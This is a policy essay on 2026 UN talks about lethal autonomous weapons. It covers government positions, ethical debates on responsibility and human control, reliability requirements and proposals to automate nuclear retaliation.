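The version adopted in September is thinner. In the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. France listed what was missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, and technical details of testing. These gaps matter for reliability because test results apply only to the version tested. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said that the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to weaken the text.

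### The November conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed at the Geneva conference to start negotiating binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked the proposal. On 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. Once the text is ready, governments will decide whether it should be binding.

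The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate is a little stronger than the old one, because the experts must now work on an instrument, not just its elements. But a single government can still reject whatever they produce in 2028.

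A large majority of states support a treaty, though the size of that majority depends on how support is defined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them members of the convention. During the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its broadest count is 130 supporters worldwide, and its director put the number of opponents at about a dozen, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

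In November 2024, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, backed further talks on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. A year later, the vote on a similar resolution was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States switched its vote from yes to no. These resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for more talks without wanting a treaty.

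The majority could write a treaty outside the convention, as other coalitions did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A new treaty would be stronger than a rule agreed within the convention but probably wouldn't cover the main military powers, whereas the weaker rule might. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen the divisions.

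### What governments say they want

Governments broadly agree that international humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that protects civilians and the wounded, applies to autonomous weapons. Russia said in September that this law is enough and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm the law is meant to prevent. It accepted that people must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how.

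The United States sounded more accommodating. Its delegate praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. But most of this work would clarify how existing law applies. JURIST reports that by November the United States was arguing for voluntary norms instead of treaty prohibitions.

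China said only that it supports developing rules within the convention and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. Its 2022 working paper would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, they operate without any human intervention, nobody can terminate them, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon needs all five features to qualify, the ban would cover almost no weapons that militaries would want, so China can support it without giving up much.

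Other governments also have reservations. India asked for time to deliberate, warned against stigmatising new technology, and pointed out that countries face different security threats. Türkiye joined the September consensus only after stating for the record that the text creates no new obligations and should not become the basis of a treaty. Austria, by contrast, said that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. Panama, which also wants a treaty, suggested cutting the annual meetings to five days if the experts were only going to repeat themselves.

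Of the participants quoted here, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the law of war, wants the strictest rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiation but asked for two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or designed to target them. The other would allow all other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict or control.

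### Who answers for the killing

Some objections to autonomous weapons would still apply however much the software improved. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best known of them in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and then asked who would be responsible when a machine commits what would otherwise be a war crime.

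The programmers are hard to blame if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong target. The commander accepted that risk, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the commander for a choice he could neither predict nor control. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. This lack of anyone to hold responsible is called the responsibility gap, and Sparrow concluded from it that armies should not use such weapons. The gap would remain even if a machine went wrong only once in a million attacks, because nobody would be responsible for the deaths in that attack.

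The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible, as he is when he orders an artillery barrage. Humanitarian law places its duties on states and people, and the December draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft also narrows Sparrow's gap, because a commander who launches a weapon whose effects he cannot anticipate has broken the rule by launching it. That reply depends on the rule being enforced. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further and argues that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

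The hard case is a commander who did everything right but whose well-tested weapon, used within its approved limits, destroyed an ambulance. He is probably not a war criminal, since most war crimes require intent or something close to it, although his country may owe compensation. The law treats a missile with a broken fin in much the same way, as an accident. That seems right for a drone that matches shapes against a list of tanks, because the drone chooses nothing in the sense Sparrow meant. His argument is stronger against a future AI agent that plans an attack for reasons its commander never considered.

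Keeping a person in the loop doesn't ensure accountability either. A person almost certainly approved the strike on the Minab school, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, nearly eight months later.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, raised a different objection in a 2013 report, arguing that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing an enemy soldier is tolerable only if someone has considered that the soldier is a human being and could have shown mercy. Software that matches a body to a target profile cannot do either, so using it to kill wrongs even a soldier whom the law allows an army to kill.

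Much of modern war already fails this standard. An artillery crew that shells a wood doesn't consider the individuals in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Defenders of the objection can answer that the artillery officer at least decided on that attack at that moment, and that most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. But an officer who sends an autonomous drone to attack the soldiers in one trench in the next ten minutes has also made a decision, and it is hardly more remote than the artillery officer's. He leaves nearly all of the deciding to the software only when his order is much broader, such as to hunt for armed men across a province for a week.

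The objection is therefore strongest against weapons that search widely for people. It does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, so a ban limited to human targets is easier to defend on these grounds than a ban on autonomy in general.

### Arkin's case for obedient machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks autonomous weapons compare favourably with people. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks any attack that breaks its coded rules from the law of war. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear, and it feels no anger or fear. Arkin argued that it also wouldn't distort new information to fit expectations, the way the crew of the USS Vincennes appears to have done.

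Arkin had reason to doubt how well human soldiers behave. In an Army survey of American troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin claimed only that robots might eventually do better than this, and he has supported a moratorium until someone shows that they do.

If he is right, rejecting the machines because of the responsibility gap would mean more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would unlawfully kill ten civilians in a campaign and machines would kill one. Someone who rejects the machines because nobody could answer for that one death accepts nine more deaths so that somebody can answer for all ten. I doubt many civilians in the area would choose that. Sparrow's side could reply that holding people responsible also prevents later crimes, and that an army which can blame its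 software has less reason to fix it. Someone persuaded by Heyns would say that the number of deaths isn't the only thing that counts, and more data could not settle that disagreement.

A fair comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons in the same situations could settle whether Arkin is right about the machines, but nobody has published one. His governor, like any run-time constraint, would also have the weakness of depending on other software, in this case to recognise a surrender. As with faster targeting, machines that caused fewer unlawful killings per attack could still cause more in total if armies attacked much more often.

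### Arguments that better machines could answer

Much of the text diplomats have written concerns reliability. The July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", which the ICRC considers essential for meaningful human control. Predictability is a separate requirement from a low error rate. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 attacks, always in heavy snow, is easier to use lawfully than one that fails equally often for no identifiable reason, because a commander can avoid using the first one in heavy snow.

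Telling civilians from combatants takes information as well as recognition. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. Software could identify the bus perfectly and still attack it unlawfully, because its shape doesn't show that the soldiers have left. A tank, by contrast, is a military object regardless of who has used it. The ICRC has proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which are the ones where good image recognition helps most.

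Better technology would weaken one of the ICRC's arguments for banning autonomous weapons that target people, but strengthen another. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Software that recognised surrender better than frightened soldiers do would weaken that argument. The ICRC also fears that armed groups, criminals and police forces would acquire the weapons. Better software would increase that danger, because a drone that reliably finds and kills a particular kind of person is more useful to a terrorist than one that often misses.

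Being able to stop the weapon is also a hard engineering problem. An operator needs a radio link to call off an attack, and armies are turning to autonomy because that link can be jammed. The December draft allowed for this by accepting self-destruction or self-deactivation as an alternative. A timer can trigger either one without a radio, but it can't respond if a school bus turns into the road ten seconds before impact.

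### Nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further in promising human control over nuclear launch. The United States, Britain and France committed to it in 2022. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia did not join either statement.

Governments sacrifice little by making these promises. No leader wants to lose control of the nuclear arsenal, and the promises don't require anyone to give up a weapon. A nuclear launch is one decision for a national leader, whereas an army that strikes 1,000 targets a day or flies thousands of drones through jamming gains a great deal from leaving some decisions to software. The promises also cover only the final decision to launch, so software could still produce the warning of an attack or rank the president's options.

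Governments have been less willing to turn the promises into shared rules. In late 2025 more than 100 countries supported a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

Presidents Trump and Xi may have reached a broader understanding in November 2026, when they discussed AI in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" could describe an officer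 who clicks "accept" on a list. That same month the United States opposed negotiations on binding rules in Geneva. On 24 November the ICRC's president argued at the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

A few strategists want to automate nuclear retaliation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give the order. They proposed an AI-based system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. An enemy would have less reason to try to kill the president if it knew that doing so would not prevent retaliation. The name "Dead Hand" comes from Perimeter, a Soviet system built to pass on a launch order if a first strike destroyed the leadership,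 though by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to act.

Lowther and McGiffin could argue that a person still decides under their plan, only earlier. Defenders of autonomous weapons say the same of a commander who sets the target and area before launch. But a drone can act on a commander's mistake only until it runs out of fuel. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. An automatic system would have needed a rule written in advance to reach the same judgment.

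Nobody could test an automated nuclear launch system enough to show that it was safe. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of launching by mistake on any given day, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 30 years would be about 1.1 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the daily risk was no higher than that would take about 3 million days without a false launch, or about 8,200 years. Missile submarines are a safer way to preserve the ability to retaliate, since they are likely to survive a first strike and their crews can wait for a person to find out what happened.
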